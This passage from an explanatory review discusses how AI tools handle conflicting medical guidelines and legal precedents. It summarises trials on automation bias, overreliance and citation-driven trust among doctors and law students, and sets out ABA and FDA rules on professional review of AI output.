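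Bose ran only ten questions against a graph of 51 judgments on an ordinary computer, and seven timed out. Of the three that finished, one produced two citations that the verifier could check, and both were in the graph. In a separate test, the verifier recognised eight real cases and rejected two invented ones. Bose didn't measure how often it detects conflicts, because that requires judgments that people have labelled, and left this for future work.

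The worked example also shows how easily such a record goes out of date. The verifier marks the bail provision, section 439 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, as still in force. India replaced that code in July 2024, although the old code still governs some proceedings that were already under way.

### Conflicts that a solver can find but not decide

Almost every judgment shows the court's rank and the date, so a program can store them and often use them to settle a conflict. Each new ruling can also settle questions for later courts. Heydari and Leowald give the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. If a court has held that the ban covers mopeds because their speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride them for fun, a later court bound by that ruling must treat an equally dangerous motor scooter the same way. An ambulance involves a consideration that no court has weighed yet,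 so the court remains free to decide that case.

A doctor's decision to put kidney protection ahead of blood pressure for one patient doesn't bind other doctors. Publication dates help resolve some conflicts between medical guidelines. Older guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors often excluded patients with an eGFR below 30, while newer ones lowered the limit to 20 or 25 or dropped it for certain uses. But dates can't settle a disagreement between two current guidelines from different societies.

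Xie and Du suggest giving systems a "Pathology Hierarchy" that ranks competing medical concerns. A programmer could start with the rule that contraindications override recommendations, which would resolve the conflict over low blood pressure. That rule wouldn't resolve the dialysis conflict or determine how much protein a frail person with obesity and kidney disease should eat. Someone with clinical knowledge would have to set those priorities, and the right ones may differ from patient to patient.

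A solver also checks only the actions that appear in the rules. Kidney guidelines recommend a combination of three types of drug where heart-failure guidelines recommend four. The kidney guidelines don't forbid the fourth, so the solver finds no contradiction, though a patient with both diseases would get different prescriptions depending on which guidelines the doctor followed. The best response to a conflict may also be in neither rule. When potassium rises in a patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor and other heart or kidney drugs, the kidney guidelines advise adjusting the other drugs instead of simply stopping the SGLT2 inhibitor. A doctor might similarly deal with low blood pressure by reducing another medicine first, but a solver that compares only "recommend" and "contraindicate" can't suggest this.

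## Whether doctors, lawyers and patients notice, and what they trust

A logic solver can detect that two guidelines conflict, but a doctor still has to decide what to do about it. Developers also count on professionals to catch a model's mistakes. When a reviewer accepts a wrong answer instead, researchers call it overreliance. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to give an automated suggestion more weight than other evidence.

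No published trial seems to have tested whether reviewers notice when an answer leaves out a conflicting guideline or precedent. The closest evidence comes from trials in which doctors received wrong advice.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. The other half got a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

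Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, graded the diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

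The 14-point loss is an average over all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors did not affect scores in the other three, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so some physicians never saw the errors.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect support made their decisions less accurate than having no AI support.

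Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

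Some of this may be deference to advice in general. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians became less accurate when given systematically biased AI recommendations, and visual explanations of those recommendations didn't eliminate the effect.

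Other trials found much less harm. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with help from an image model, which was wrong in 120 of them. Only 12 diagnoses met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, reports an automation bias rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this bias more common but seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

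These trials used image models rather than language models. They also differ in how common the errors were and whether researchers had planted them, so no single rate describes how often professionals catch AI errors.

Review clearly helps when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A doctor can compare such a note with the conversation that just took place. The same paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to recognise what is absent. A model makes this kind of omission when it follows one guideline without mentioning a conflicting one, and a doctor who has never heard of the other guideline has nothing to compare the answer with.

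### Correct advice that doctors leave out

Reviewers also ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised study with 101 US generalist physicians, using questions adapted from real requests to specialists. Each physician wrote plans for six patients: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. Specialists had rated the possible actions for each patient, and the scoring gave more weight to errors that could cause severe harm.

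Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many models did alone. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the model per case and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had included everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both their own answers and the model's. The physicians and the model evidently made different mistakes.

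The same researchers tested models on their own and found that omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. They point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks like a complete one. A physician who checks only the statements in an answer will miss omissions.

A model can also check the doctor's work. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible errors. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

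Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the approach in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and more appropriate treatment plans. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other group's, a difference that wasn't statistically significant after adjustment for clinic and clinician.

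Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts. They considered 91.8% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged the officers' response clinically justified in 28.4% of cases.

Overreliance was evidently not the main problem in these clinics, where officers often disregarded valid alerts. A busy clinician may likewise skip past a notice that two guidelines disagree.

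### Law students with and without a retrieval tool

In the best-known legal trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues asked 127 law students to complete six realistic assignments, such as an email to a client, a legal memo and a contract. Each student did two assignments without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves sources. The figures in the table come from LawSites' *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), which covered an early version of the paper.

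| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI (retrieval) | o1-preview (no retrieval) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher quality, on the assignments that improved | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Less time, on five of the six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Invented content in the finished work | 3 instances | 11 instances |

*New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025) reports that students with Vincent AI invented about as much as students without AI. Vincent AI's retrieval therefore seems to have prevented the extra inventions that came with o1-preview, although the numbers are small. If all the students finished their work, each condition had 254 assignments, which gives about one invention per 85 assignments with Vincent AI and one per 23 with o1-preview. Students could remove inventions before submitting, so the counts reflect both the student and the tool.

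Quality rose mainly because the work was clearer, better organised and more professional. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, so a reviewer may think a well-organised memo is more reliable than it is. Counting invented material would also presumably miss a real precedent that a later court had overruled, or one that the memo misdescribed, as in the *Farris* brief.

A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota tested a task closer to reconciling sources. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 law students five legal sources on an unfamiliar subject and asked them to combine them into a single statement of the rule and its exceptions. Half the students used Gemini 2.5 Pro. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that their memos were 50% to 70% better than the other students' and took less time.

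All the students then applied the rule to a client's problem without AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that the researchers had expected early AI use to weaken understanding, but the students who had used Gemini did better on this task too. A good summary of the sources apparently gave them a better starting point.

In the last task, all the students had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Part of this pattern could be regression to the mean, since students who score unusually high or low once tend to score closer to average the next time, and no group revised without AI for comparison. Still, the researchers' advice not to rely on AI when rushed or tired seems sensible, as a rushed or tired lawyer is also unlikely to check whether each cited case still stands.

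### When advice follows the guideline and doctors still disagree

Doctors may reject advice that matches a guideline, sometimes with good reason. Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, studied intensive-care patients at high risk of needing a ventilator. Doctors can often first treat these patients with high-flow oxygen through the nose or with noninvasive ventilation, which usually pushes air through a mask. Each treatment has its own guideline.

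The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a summary of both guidelines, the patient's data and notes, and a recommendation from a separate statistical model, which Claude could confirm or change. Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases, chosen for variety and to include disagreements between Claude and the statistical model. Claude's advice matched the guidelines in 19 cases (95%), but the physicians' overall verdict was to agree with it in only 13 (65%).

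Three things explain most of the gap:

- *Missing contraindications.* Claude recommended noninvasive ventilation for some patients whom the physicians thought unsuitable because of right-sided heart failure, vomiting of blood or confusion. The guideline summary in the prompt didn't emphasise such exceptions, partly because doctors often have to check for them at the bedside.
- *Faulty explanations.* The explanation contained a clinically significant error in three cases and left out important information in six. A reviewer may reasonably distrust a recommendation that comes with a bad argument, even if the recommendation is right.
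- *More than one acceptable treatment.* The three physicians didn't always agree with one another. Individually, they agreed with Claude in 17, 14 and 15 of the 20 cases.

The guideline summary also has overlapping rules, like those on SGLT2 inhibitors. It lists pneumonia with low blood oxygen as a reason for high-flow oxygen, and a weakened immune system with mild to moderate respiratory failure as a reason for noninvasive ventilation. Some patients have both conditions. The summary gives priority to a "clear" indication for noninvasive ventilation, but its recommendation for patients with weakened immunity is conditional. An answer could therefore cite a guideline for either treatment.

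A physician's disagreement doesn't prove that the model was wrong, and agreement with physicians or guidelines is an incomplete measure of whether its advice was good for the patient. Among 759 patients for whom Claude recommended noninvasive ventilation, 21.2% of those who received it later needed a breathing tube, compared with 28.7% of those who got high-flow oxygen instead. The data were observational, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

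### Citations and warranted trust

Trust is warranted when a reader accepts a model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* by recording what physicians did with answers that had citations. It can't be measured with a survey that only covers how much people trust a model.

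The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. For each question, they gave their own answer, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout, and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could keep or change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

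In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both. In those cases, whether the final decision was right depended on whether the physician accepted CORA's answer.

| CORA's answer | At least one citation seemed to support it? | Accepted | Rejected | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (physician wrong at first) | Yes | 93 | 28 | 77% |
| Right (physician wrong at first) | No | 17 | 33 | 34% |
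| Wrong (physician right at first) | Yes | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Wrong (physician right at first) | No | 2 | 23 | 8% |

The physicians accepted 110 of CORA's right answers and rejected 31 of its wrong ones, so they were right to trust or distrust it in 141 of the 219 decisions (64%). If they had accepted every answer, they would have been right in 171 (78%). That would have raised their average accuracy, but they would also have abandoned all 48 of their own correct answers instead of 17. A system's effect on average accuracy therefore can't show whether people rely on it appropriately.

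Citations seem to have mattered more to the physicians than whether the answer was right. When they thought a citation supported the answer, they accepted 77% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Overall, they told right answers from wrong ones better than this, because right answers more often had citations that seemed to support them.

The figures for wrong answers are imprecise because they rest on only 48 decisions. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those already inclined to accept the answer may have read its citations more generously. In that case, the citations didn't cause the acceptance. The study had no version of CORA without citations for comparison, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they would need to vary the citations experimentally to determine whether they affect acceptance.

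Conflicting guidelines could make the problem worse. Chanda and colleagues note that each exam question had one correct answer, so no source could have supported CORA's wrong answers. A reader could therefore have caught the error by reading the passage closely. Close reading wouldn't reveal an undisclosed choice between guidelines like those in the ME/CFS example, because the cited source does support the answer. The study also doesn't show whether knowing who wrote a passage helps, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that the physicians would judge only the text.

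Citations can also raise trust without providing any evidence. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts trusted a model's answers more when they came with citations, even if the researchers had picked those citations at random.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and lay readers

If citations can raise trust too much, a statement of uncertainty might lower it to the right level. Kim, Liao, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They asked 404 people medical questions and showed most of these participants answers from a fictional AI search engine, some right and some wrong. They varied whether and how the AI's answers expressed uncertainty, then measured participants' confidence in the system, how often participants agreed with it and how often their own answers were right.

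First-person wording, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less likely to agree with the system and more accurate overall. It apparently reduced overreliance on wrong answers but didn't eliminate it. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. Telling readers that two medical societies disagree may also have a weak effect, because that statement is impersonal too. But it gives them specific names to look up, which a general expression of doubt doesn't.

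Expressions of uncertainty also need to appear on the answers that are likely to be wrong. LLRX reports that *Large Legal Fictions*, a large study of legal questions, found no correlation between a model's expressed confidence and its accuracy. LLRX also describes OpenAI's o3 applying overruled law in an exam. The model relied on the *Chevron* doctrine, which had required courts to defer to many agency interpretations of unclear laws. The Supreme Court had overruled the doctrine in June 2024, a month after the model's training data ended. A model in that position has no basis for expressing doubt, because nothing in its training data suggests that the law has changed.

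Disclosing disagreement may have a downside. In *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information on Responses to Subsequent Unrelated Health Messages* (2022), Nagler, Vogel, Gollust and colleagues randomly assigned US adults to see news stories and social media posts on several health topics, either with or without conflicting claims. People who had seen the conflicting versions were later less receptive to health campaigns on other topics, even ones on which experts agree. The experiment didn't involve AI, and a clear explanation of why two guidelines differ may put people off less than a stream of contradictory headlines. Still, the result is a good reason not to present settled questions as open.

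Patients may also not know which details to give a chatbot or which parts of its answer matter. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial that used ten medical scenarios. People who asked a chatbot made no better health decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search.

In *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Seabrooke, Krook and colleagues showed lay people legal advice written by either a lawyer or a language model. When participants didn't know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. The study didn't measure whether the advice was correct, so it can't show whether their trust was warranted.

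Experts sometimes rate AI answers highly too. In a study reported by Stanford University (2026), law professors answered 40 contract-law questions, then judged one another's answers and those of AI systems without knowing who had written which. The AI systems did about as well as the best professor. High trust in such answers may be reasonable, but most clients can't judge a legal argument as well as a law professor can.

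No published study seems to have compared how readers respond to an answer that discloses a real conflict between sources and to one that follows one source without mentioning the conflict. It is therefore unknown whether disclosure helps doctors, lawyers or patients make better decisions or just makes them less confident.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could ask kidney specialists and family doctors whether a dialysis patient should stay on an SGLT2 inhibitor, and randomly show them one of three answers: one citing only the guideline in favour, one citing only the guideline against, or one citing both. They could record which treatment the doctors chose, how confident they were and whether they opened the guidelines. Similar questions with settled answers would show whether disclosing conflicts between guidelines makes doctors doubt advice they should accept.

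### What the rules ask of the reviewer

US professional rules already call for lawyers to do this checking. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, issued an advisory opinion on generative AI in 2024 (Formal Opinion 512). Under the opinion, lawyers should understand what a tool can and can't do, and check its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread every contract.

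The opinion is stricter about documents for a court. Before filing, lawyers must review the analysis and citations and correct any errors, including the omission of controlling authority. A separate ABA rule requires them to tell the court about any controlling precedent they know of that goes directly against their client, if the other side hasn't mentioned it. Even when they don't know of one, the duty of competence still requires adequate research. A model that follows one precedent without mentioning a conflicting one can therefore lead a lawyer to break a professional duty.

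In medicine, the main US rule applies to the software rather than the doctor. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts software that advises health professionals if it meets certain conditions. One is that professionals can independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers explain in plain language the data and logic behind the advice and how they validated it.

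Being able to review the basis of a recommendation is necessary but may not be enough. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study could read every passage that CORA cited, but they still gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong one. If the software shows only one of two conflicting guidelines, reviewing that guideline also won't reveal that the software left out the other.

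Under its revised guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software just because it gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate. If two current guidelines support different treatments, that condition arguably isn't met, so developers may have a regulatory reason to show both.

The exemption covers only software for health professionals, and the ABA's opinion applies only to lawyers. No professional has a duty to check a general-purpose chatbot's advice before a patient or a person without a lawyer acts on it.
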